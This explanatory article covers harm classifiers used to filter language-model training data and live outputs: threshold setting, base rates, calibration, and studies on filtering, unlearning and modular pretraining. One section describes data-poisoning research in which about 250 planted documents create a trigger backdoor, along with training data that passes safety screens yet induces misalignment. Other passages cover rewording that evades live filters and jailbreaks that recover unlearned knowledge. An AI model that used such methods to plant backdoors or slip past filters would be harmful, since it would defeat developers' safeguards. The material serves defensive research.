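# Harm filters on training data and on live outputs: what their errors cost and where to set their thresholds

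## One classifier, two uses: scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A harm classifier is a model, or sometimes a list of rules, that scores how likely a piece of text or an image is to be harmful under a written definition. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use harm classifiers at two points. Before training, they can use one as a training-data filter, deleting any data that scores too high so that the model never learns from it. After release, they can use one as a live filter, blocking requests or answers that score too high in people's conversations with the model.

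Nearly the same classifier can filter both training data and live outputs. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) screened training documents with a type of classifier that their colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had developed to stop conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both uses, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes or blocks an item. The filter also makes the same two kinds of error in both, letting some harmful items through and flagging some harmless ones.

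### Before training

Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the text of an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. Fine-tuning then uses smaller, hand-picked data to shape how the model behaves. A filter can screen the data used in either stage.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-data filter in unusual detail. The team wanted a model without knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon, and their main pretraining collection held about 410 million documents. To save computation, they first searched the text for 6,178 technical terms instead of running a neural network on every document. About 8.4% of the documents contained two or more of the terms. The strict version of the filter removed all of these. In a more lenient version, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled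 papers scored each of them in chunks, and the filter removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Even the version that used the most computation added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The same experiments used one classifier at two thresholds. It removed about 2% of the data for the last phase of pretraining at a threshold of 0.5 and about 5% at 0.0105, because a lower threshold flags more of the data.

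A training-data filter scores each document once, with nobody waiting for the result. Until training starts, the developer can read the removed documents, change the threshold and rerun the filter. After training, the effects of that choice are built into the model, and Chen and colleagues point out that existing methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities.

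### During a conversation

A live filter has to work quickly. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as the model produced it, rescored it at every token (a word or a piece of one), and cut it off as soon as a score passed the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design so that the classifier reads the answer together with the request, because an answer that refers to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" looks innocent on its own. It also split the work much as O'Brien and colleagues did. A classifier that needs little computing checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, which makes the decision. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A false alarm at the first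 stage therefore adds a little computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

Some designs are too slow for live use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that a live filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict took about ten seconds per verdict. A filter that returned a score directly took 68 milliseconds, fast enough to run again after every sentence of an answer. When a live filter blocks something, the user usually gets a canned apology, as Google notes in its guidance for developers.

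It's also less obvious what a live filter should score. A document has a beginning and an end, but the signs of risk in live use can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", as OpenAI wrote in May 2026 about its work on self-harm and threats to others. A filter that scores one exchange at a time can pass every exchange in a conversation that it should have stopped.

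### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that the filter lets through. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before filtering.

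A classifier's precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the data, though people often quote it as a fixed property of the classifier. Recall depends only on how the classifier treats harmful items, and the false-positive rate only on how it treats harmless ones, so both can stay the same when the mix changes. Moving the same classifier to data where harmful items are a thousand times rarer sharply lowers its precision.

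All of these numbers also depend on the written definition of harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted pages from three large web collections and classed 2.1% to 4.1% as toxic, meaning they promote or enable harm. They classed another 3.4% to 10.6% as "topical", such as news reports of violence or clinical pages about eating disorders. Counting topical pages as harmful gives a much higher base rate and changes which of the filter's decisions count as errors, even if it flags the same pages.

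### A rule for the threshold

The standard way to set a threshold comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: for each item, take the action with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the item is harmful, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false positive, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the item through does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging it does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The filter should therefore flag the item when

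p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it falls to 0.01, so the filter should flag even an item that is 98% likely to be harmless. If a false positive is 9 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9.

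The costs can differ from item to item. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a thief is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. The costs of errors on harmful text vary at least as much. An insult and a recipe for nerve gas have very different values of C_FN, so a filter that covers both has good reason to use more than one threshold.

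The rule's arithmetic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how far each of the rule's three assumptions holds before training or in live use.

The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that one in ten of all the items with a score of 0.1 really is harmful. Many classifiers rank items well but still get the probabilities wrong. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) describe an alternative that doesn't rely on the scores being true probabilities, which is to try different thresholds on labelled examples and choose the one whose errors do the least damage. Harm classifiers have often needed this method. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of more than 10 percentage points even for the better classifiers, which were mostly overconfident. Na's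 fast filter had a smaller gap of 4.3 points. The slow filter that Na compared it with gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change almost no decisions. A threshold can also work poorly on new kinds of data. In *UniGuard* (2026), researchers tuned a classifier to decide 80% of cases by itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. Without special training for calibration, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three unfamiliar test sets.

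This makes published thresholds hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105 for their training-data filter, and Chen and colleagues highlight results at 0.939 for theirs. Almost certainly neither team weighed the two kinds of error the way the rule would imply if both numbers were true probabilities. The first team would have thought a miss 94 times as bad as a false positive, and the second would have thought a false positive 15 times as bad as a miss. But the two classifiers use different scales, and Chen and colleagues compared how models did on tests after filtering at different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set the final threshold in their early live systems at the score where the classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

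The harm from errors also has to add up item by item, so that two misses are exactly twice as bad as one. This assumption fails if a single surviving document teaches the model everything the other copies would have. It fails in the opposite direction if an attacker needs many answers before any is useful. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with the great majority of steps. If they are right, the first miss matters far less than the one that gives the novice the last answer they need.

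Finally, a score can be read as a probability of harm only if nobody is choosing items to beat the filter. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of harm only among items like those on which the developer checked the scores. If somebody rewrites a harmful request until it scores 0.02, the request is still harmful.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose that a developer filters 1,000,000 documents of which 1% are harmful, with a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. The filter catches 9,800 of the 10,000 harmful documents and misses 200. If those 9,800 are 44% of everything it flags, it must also remove about 12,500 harmless documents, or roughly 1.3% of the harmless ones. (The two percentages are those of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, on a test set where about 36% of documents were targets, so a precision of 44% at a base rate of 1% is an assumption made for the sake of the arithmetic.)

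Now take the same recall and the same false-positive rate to 1,000,000 live requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Training documents | Live requests |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful items | 10,000 | 10 |
| Harmful items flagged | 9,800 | about 10 |
| Harmful items missed | 200 | 0.2 on average |
| Harmless items flagged | about 12,500 | about 12,600 |
| Precision | 44% | 0.08% |

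Before training, the filter removes a little more than one harmless document for each harmful one, while in live use it raises nearly 1,300 false alarms for each harmful exchange it catches. The live rate of ten harmful exchanges in a million is illustrative, but low base rates are normal in live traffic. OpenAI, describing its work on sensitive conversations in October 2025, called mental health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". Low base rates are one reason live filters have to run at low false-positive rates, often below 1% according to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). The finished system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, including both correct and mistaken flags.

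The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them traces of a break-in. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags about one harmless entry in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be paying attention to them. The number of misses also depends on how common the harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a model that fails 1% of the time on a common kind of harm will fail far more often in practice than one that fails 1% of the time on a rare kind.

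A change of base rate also changes what a score means. Elkan worked out the correction, which is easiest to follow in odds. If a classifier's scores are accurate on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. The same evidence gives about an 8% chance of harm among documents with a base rate of 1%, and about 0.009% among live requests with a base rate of ten in a million. By the cost rule, flagging the document is worthwhile if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false positive, and flagging the live request if it is more than 11,000 times as bad.

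### Who pays for each error

The costs in the rule fall on different people at the two stages, and mistakes are easier to correct in a live filter than in a training-data filter. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against weapons misuse, it said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. A developer can't similarly restore a document that was missing when training began. Mistakes are harder still to correct in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer can't recall the copies or enforce a live filter on them.

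| Error | Who bears the cost | Who can see it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter keeps a harmful document | People harmed through what the model learned from it | The developer, by testing the finished model | Retrain, suppress the knowledge or add a live filter; none of these reaches open-weight copies already downloaded |
| Training-data filter removes a harmless document | Every later user who needs that knowledge | The developer, by checking removed documents or training a second model without the filter; users just get a worse answer | Train further on the missing text, or supply it in the prompt |
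| Live filter passes a harmful exchange | People harmed through use of the answer | The user who received it; the developer, from logs, tests or reports | Nobody can take the answer back, but the developer can change the filter before the next request |
| Live filter blocks a harmless request | The user who made it | That user, at once; the developer sees a flag, with no sign that it is wrong | The user rephrases or complains; the developer raises the threshold or retrains the classifier |

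## When harmful text slips past the training-data filter

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software calculates how small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, would have made the right tokens more likely. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction given by this calculation, which is called the gradient. A harmful document that the filter missed changes the parameters slightly, in the same way as any other document.

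Training on a single harmful document usually has little lasting effect on a model. But if ten papers describe the same technique in different words, they mostly change the model in the same direction, and their effects add up. The harm from a missed document therefore depends on how many others on the same topic also got through the filter.

The harm from missing one more document on a topic depends on how much it adds to what the model has learned from the others that got through. If the first few documents teach most of what there is to learn, a filter that cuts 10,000 documents to 1,000 achieves little, and most of its value comes from catching the last few hundred. If the model learns nothing from the documents until they reach some minimum number, and then improves sharply, a handful of misses does no harm, and the developer only has to keep the number of misses below that minimum.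 Experiments have found something like both patterns, for different kinds of learning.

### A small share of misses

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied misses directly in *Beyond Data Filtering* by setting up a case where they knew the right label for every document. They took TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories in English, and had an AI model translate it into Spanish. Spanish was the target knowledge, which the filter should keep out of the model. They could then let any share of the Spanish stories through and see how much Spanish the model picked up. The main models had 64 million parameters and trained on up to 1.2 billion tokens. The researchers measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, so a successful filter leaves a high loss on Spanish.

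The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. A filter that caught 99% of the Spanish already did measurably worse than a perfect one. This looks like the steep curve, where the model learns the most from the first few documents.

Spanish is an extreme case, though. One percent of the Spanish text was still about 7 million tokens, and nearly every story repeats the same common words and grammar, so almost any sample teaches a good part of the language. Instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure are scattered over far fewer documents, many of which don't overlap. The experiment shows that misses can have an effect far out of proportion to their share of the data, but it probably overstates how quickly a model would learn rare technical facts.

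Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern with medical knowledge, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter marked individual tokens instead of whole documents. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and those automatically generated labels also contained mistakes. To imitate worse classifiers, they randomly flipped some of its decisions in both directions. Flipping 5% of them raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Small increases in error above 11% made the filter much less effective, while further increases had a smaller and smaller effect.

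Random flips may do more damage than a real classifier's mistakes because they let through the core of a medical textbook as often as a passing mention of a hospital. A real classifier probably makes more of its mistakes on borderline text.

### Confining what the filter misses

Shilov and colleagues also tested a way of training on badly sorted data without letting the misses spread through the whole model. Their method, selective gradient masking, refines an earlier one called gradient routing. It reserves a small part of the model for the target knowledge and deletes that part at the end:

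1. Before training, the developer reserves a few components in every layer of the model. In the Spanish experiment, these were one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units, which process each token separately.
2. The developer sorts the training text into three groups: text that is confidently target, text that is confidently harmless, and everything else, which stays unlabelled.
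3. On target text, the whole model makes predictions and the software calculates all the gradients as usual. It then sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved parameters change.
4. On harmless text, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, training runs normally and any parameter can change.
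6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

A missed document ends up in the unlabelled group, where no rule confines its effect to the reserved parameters. Most of what the model learns from it seems to end up in those parameters anyway. Shilov and colleagues propose that labelled Spanish text makes the reserved parameters good at Spanish, and that further Spanish text then mostly adjusts the parameters already handling Spanish. Their measurements partly support this. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did. But the two languages changed the other parameters by similar amounts, which is harder to reconcile with how little Spanish those parameters learned. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

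With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, or less than 1% as many. The proportion that leaked into the rest of the model fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With an ordinary filter, the model learns fully from every token that gets through.

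The team then tried a real classifier with its natural mistakes. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the target. Wikipedia's own topic classifier put 3.7% of the text in that category. A weak filter removed only those articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because biology often turns up in them. To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much of its training computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

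| Knowledge tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (the target) | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography and history | 110% | 115% | 95% |

The filtered models scored above 100% on general subjects because they were trained with the same computation on less biology and more of everything else. Gradient masking, by contrast, set the model back on general knowledge by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of its training computation (the paper gives both figures).

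Filters did better in these results than in the Spanish ones. Articles on other topics must still have contained plenty of biology, yet even with the weak filter, the model learned only about as much biology as an unfiltered model would learn from 5% of the computation. The strict filter hardly improved on that, and the model lost most of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter, and it damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter but less than the strict one. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might look practical on these numbers, but they reply that loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that the largest models might learn a great deal from the few examples that remain.

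Their own models can't settle that question because they are thousands of times smaller than today's leading systems, too small for tests of weapons knowledge to give meaningful results. Biology also probably made up a much larger share of their training text than dangerous material would in a real training set.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave each model a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document had an accurate label, removing the modules worked about as well as filtering. They then withheld half of the labels, so about half of the restricted text got past the filter. The filtered models became as good at the restricted subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the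 way through its training, while the models with their modules removed matched an unfiltered model 60% of the way through.

Neither number would be zero even with perfect labels, because general text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict the words of a virology paper. But 60% is a lot to leave behind. Removable modules reduce the damage from a classifier that misses half its targets, though a developer would still want a better classifier.

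### Larger models and planted documents

Much of the worry about a few missed documents in a huge collection comes from research on sabotage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in pretraining data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase, in this case producing gibberish. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

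The team trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. A hundred documents didn't create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples determined whether a model learned to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

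If ordinary harmful knowledge behaved like this, filters would have to improve as training collections grew. The filter in the earlier example missed 200 of 10,000 harmful documents. In a collection 20 times as large with the same share of harmful documents, it would miss 4,000. To keep the number at 200, the filter would need 99.9% recall. Shilov and colleagues conclude from the poisoning results that larger models need more accurate classifiers for the same level of protection.

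The figure of 250 probably doesn't carry over to ordinary facts. An attacker can write every planted document to teach the same association, and because the trigger appears nowhere else, no clean text contradicts that association. The documents a filter misses on a dangerous subject vary much more. Among 250 of them, one fact might appear 50 times and another only once. The planted behaviour is also very simple, since producing gibberish takes no skill and the model in the other experiment could already write German. A difficult laboratory procedure involves many connected facts, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours take more documents to learn.

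Harmless text helps a model learn ordinary facts, but it doesn't help with a trigger. A model trained on thousands of chemistry papers may need only a few more documents to fill in a missing step. So the number of harmful documents needed to teach a model dangerous knowledge could be higher or lower than 250, and it probably varies a lot by topic.

In direct experiments so far, filtering has been more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering set medical ability back further in the larger ones, even with an imperfect classifier. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend up to 5 billion parameters, with accurate labels. But these models are small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses, with very capable models learning a dangerous skill from a few samples that slip through.

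In principle, a good enough classifier could recognise all the missed text described so far, including the gibberish, but some harmful training data is harder to catch. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so that it behaves in harmful ways its developers never intended. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poison more effective. A filter that judges each document separately cannot detect an effect that depends on the rest of the collection.

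### Lowering the threshold

For harmful text that a classifier can recognise, the most obvious way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold and accept the loss of more harmless text. Rathi and Radford argue that this can make even a poor classifier useful, as long as the developer can do enough pretraining.

For example, suppose that lowering the threshold raises recall from 90% to 99% and raises the share of harmless text removed from 2% to 30%. A tenth as much target text then gets through, while the harmless text that remains falls by less than a third. A larger model can make up for some of that loss because it learns more from each document.

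Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at different thresholds. They chose each threshold by the share of all tokens it would remove. In a related experiment in the same paper, that share ran from 3% to 50%. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters brought them closer to what the researchers wanted, which was poor predictions of medical text and good predictions of other text. At any given size, though, aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else, so a developer who wants the same general ability needs a larger model or more training.

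The experiment supports only part of the argument. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, so they didn't test whether the method works with a poor one. Their claim about poor classifiers assumes that the developer can scale up the model indefinitely, which no developer can do. The method also needs a classifier that ranks most target text above most harmless text. If some dangerous documents use unfamiliar wording and get the lowest scores, the developer would have to discard nearly all the data to remove them.

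If a model learns the most about a topic from the first few documents, the developer would have to lower the filter's threshold until almost no documents on that topic remained.

Improving the classifier reduces this problem, and the examples used to train it don't always have to be perfect. Rathi and Radford had a small, weak classifier label some text, then trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one when both labelled individual tokens, but less accurate when they labelled whole documents.

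### Repairing a model after training

A developer may discover only after training that a model contains too much information about a dangerous subject. Retraining on better-filtered data is the most thorough remedy and by far the most expensive. Running the filter again is cheap, but the developer also has to pay for training again. Roland and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to train separate versions of a leading model on differently filtered data. Training five versions of their own model took five times as much computation as training one.

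Going back to a copy of the model saved partway through training rarely helps. If 200 missed documents are scattered at random through the data, the first will appear, on average, about 0.5% of the way in, so most saved copies will already have trained on some of them. Tests of the finished model also don't identify which documents the unwanted knowledge came from. Before training the next model, the developer has to find those documents with a lower threshold or a better classifier, or that model will learn from them too.

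Unlearning takes much less compute. It trains the finished model a little further to damage its grasp of a chosen subject. One widely used method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads text on that subject and is designed to preserve its activity on other text. The knowledge tends to come back easily. When Shilov and colleagues used RMU to remove biology from their Wikipedia model and then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included biology, it returned to the level of an unfiltered model after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The model trained with gradient masking took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, about the same as the filtered models.

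Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning in other tests, but the size of the gap varied. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after their best form of filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering out whole documents. Roland and colleagues tried another unlearning method, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted text, and fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

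Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters or to a service that fine-tunes it for customers, so these results matter most for open-weight models. But unlearning can also fail without such access. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreaks or just rephrased questions recovered the suppressed information.

Backdoors may fade if the developer continues pretraining on clean text. Souly and colleagues saw the language-switching backdoor weaken slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed varied with how they had mixed the planted documents into the data. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that companies normally apply before release.

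Gradient masking and removable modules let a developer remove harmful knowledge by deleting the parameters that hold it, which takes almost no compute because the model needs no further training. But the developer must choose the subject before pretraining starts and label enough examples for the knowledge to collect in those parameters.

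## When the training-data filter removes harmless text

Deleting one harmless document usually has almost no effect on a model. A large training collection covers most subjects many times over, so a model that misses one introduction to cell biology learns the same material from another. The effect grows as the filter deletes more documents that cover the same material, and if it deletes the only document that contains a fact, the model may never learn that fact. If the first few documents on a subject teach most of what there is to learn, as in the Spanish experiment, a filter can delete a lot of harmless text before the model gets noticeably worse.

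In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained nine language models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a well-known text collection, the Pile, with one kind of text left out. They compared these with a model trained on the whole collection. Without academic papers, 13% of the collection, the model scored 2.2% higher on academic questions. Without PubMed, a database of biomedical papers that made up 15%, the model scored 5.8% lower on biomedical questions. Removing general web pages lowered academic scores the most, by 5.9%. The researchers suspect that web pages and books cover enough academic topics to substitute for the academic papers. The biomedical papers seem to have had fewer substitutes in the rest of the collection.

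These figures come from one training run each, and some are hard to explain. Removing PubMed, for example, also lowered scores on common-sense questions by 5.9%. Either the results are noisy by several percent, or removing one subject can unexpectedly lower scores on another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the second possibility as an open question.

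A real filter deletes only part of a source, and it deletes more harmless text on some subjects than on others. The filter in the earlier worked example removed about 1.3% of the harmless documents. If it had picked them at random, a fact that appeared in only two documents would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of disappearing. But classifiers make most of their false alarms on text that resembles the target. Suppose the same filter removes 60% of harmless virology papers. A fact that appears in only two of those papers then has a 36% chance of disappearing, and a fact that appears in five has an 8% chance. The real odds are probably worse, because papers about the same fact share a vocabulary and the filter will tend to delete them together. So a filter with a tiny false-positive rate over the whole collection can still remove much of the adjacent knowledge, meaning the wanted knowledge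 closest in subject to the target.

### A loss that nobody reports

Unlike a blocked request, a gap in the model's knowledge produces no refusal. The user still gets an answer, and it may sound confident.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of training data and asked their largest models common health questions. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one filtered model answered that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F and Covid when it is below 70°F. Another gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. The model trained on unfiltered data gave broadly sensible answers to both questions. These experiments removed medical text on purpose, but a model would presumably fail in the same way on a harmless subject that a filter had thinned out by mistake. Users could not tell from such an answer that a filter was responsible.

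A developer can read a sample of the deleted documents to see what the filter removed. To find out what the model failed to learn, the developer could train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two. For a leading model, this would roughly double the cost of pretraining, so nearly all the evidence comes from much smaller models.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Users noticed the damage from filtering in Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in late 2022. The developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and used a classifier to filter out pornography. The classifier scored each image on how likely it was to be unsafe. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1 and calls it "conservative".

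The filter was too strict. Pornography usually shows people, and the classifier evidently gave many harmless pictures of people scores above 0.1. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data. Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, though the model had improved at architecture, landscapes and wildlife.

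Version 2.1 followed within weeks. Its filter threshold was 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, a copy of the developers' notes hosted on a platform for sharing AI models. Stability AI took the base version of 2.0, which had trained for 1.4 million steps, and trained it for another 220,000 with the looser filter. The company reported fewer false positives and better anatomy and hands.

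If the scores were true probabilities, the cost rule would imply that the company first considered a miss 9 times as bad as a false positive, and a few weeks later considered a false positive 49 times as bad as a miss. More likely, nobody had checked closely enough how many ordinary pictures scored between the two thresholds.

The company did not publish how many images it had deleted or how much the looser threshold helped, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone. But the case shows that a developer can repair at least some of the damage by training further on the missing data, at a fraction of the original cost. The repair also depended on users noticing the problem. Anybody can see a badly drawn hand, and these users had an older version to compare with. Gaps in a language model's knowledge of viruses would be much harder to spot.

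### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues looked for hidden losses from filtering by training pairs of language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so other text replaced whatever the filter deleted and both models trained on the same number of documents. A developer with no spare text would have to train on less data, and this experiment doesn't measure the effect of that.

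The team first compared six ways of scoring a document:

- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, judged whether the document was harmful.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, made the same judgement from written instructions.
- A model fine-tuned on weapons text tried to predict the document. If it did much better than an ordinary model, the document was probably about weapons.
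- A model with weapons documents in its prompt did the same, without fine-tuning.
- FastText, a very cheap method, scored the document from the words and pairs of words in it.
- A simple search measured how densely the document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items.

There were no labelled documents to test these on, so the team generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of it without safety training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The researchers compared all the classifiers except the list of names, which covers only some of the harms. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. The instructed Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

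Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the small model did the main scan. The team tried adding a second step using Sonnet and a parallel search for the listed names. The name search made no consistent difference. With Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so removing harmless documents brought no safety benefit.

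Chen and colleagues suspect that the generated documents were too unlike real web pages. That seems plausible, because an answer to a school chemistry question is easy to tell apart from an answer to a question about nerve agents. Real collections also contain safety manuals, histories of chemical warfare and papers on vaccines, and a filter's false positives depend largely on how it handles such text. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a classifier can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples than from brief instructions. Whatever the cause, a developer who trusted the F1 scores would have added the component that ruined the filter.

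The team went on with the small classifier alone, and trained models on data filtered at a range of thresholds. Aggressive filtering mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they highlight, 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that guessed would get 25% of these questions right, so the researchers counted only what each model scored above that:

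(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The team reports that the filtered model's lead over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Each model's accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points either way, and the ends of those ranges give a reduction of between 25% and 41%.

Even the unfiltered model could answer few questions about weapons. Its accuracy was 33.7%, which means that it could answer about 12% of the questions if it guessed at random on the rest. On the same assumption, the filtered model could answer about 8%.

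At this threshold, there was no significant drop on any of the tests of harmless ability, which covered chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, code and prose, although the mathematics results were noisy. This is good evidence that a fairly lenient filter doesn't have to damage a model's general ability. It's weaker evidence about harmless knowledge closely related to the filtered material. Biology exam questions mostly cover material that thousands of pages repeat, so a model can still learn it after the filter removes many of those pages. A vaccine researcher's questions would be a harder test, because far fewer documents contain the answers.

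### Deleting words instead of documents

Much of the harmless text that a filter deletes is in documents it was right to flag. When Rathi and Radford ran a classifier for medical content on educational web pages, it flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the unflagged documents also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none. When a page contains one harmful sentence, a filter that works on whole documents has to either delete the whole page or keep the sentence.

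Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering individual tokens instead. In masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the surrounding text coherent, although the model may learn some medical knowledge from the context. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word, but this leaves the text full of gaps.

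One study compared token and document filtering on the task of removing medicine from training data while keeping biology. The line between the two subjects was fairly arbitrary, as it would be for weapons. Virology and immunology counted as medicine, while public health and non-medical biochemistry didn't. The study measured how well models of 521 million parameters predicted medical and biological papers when the filters removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two kinds of filter worsened predictions of medical papers equally, the token filter worsened predictions of biological papers less.

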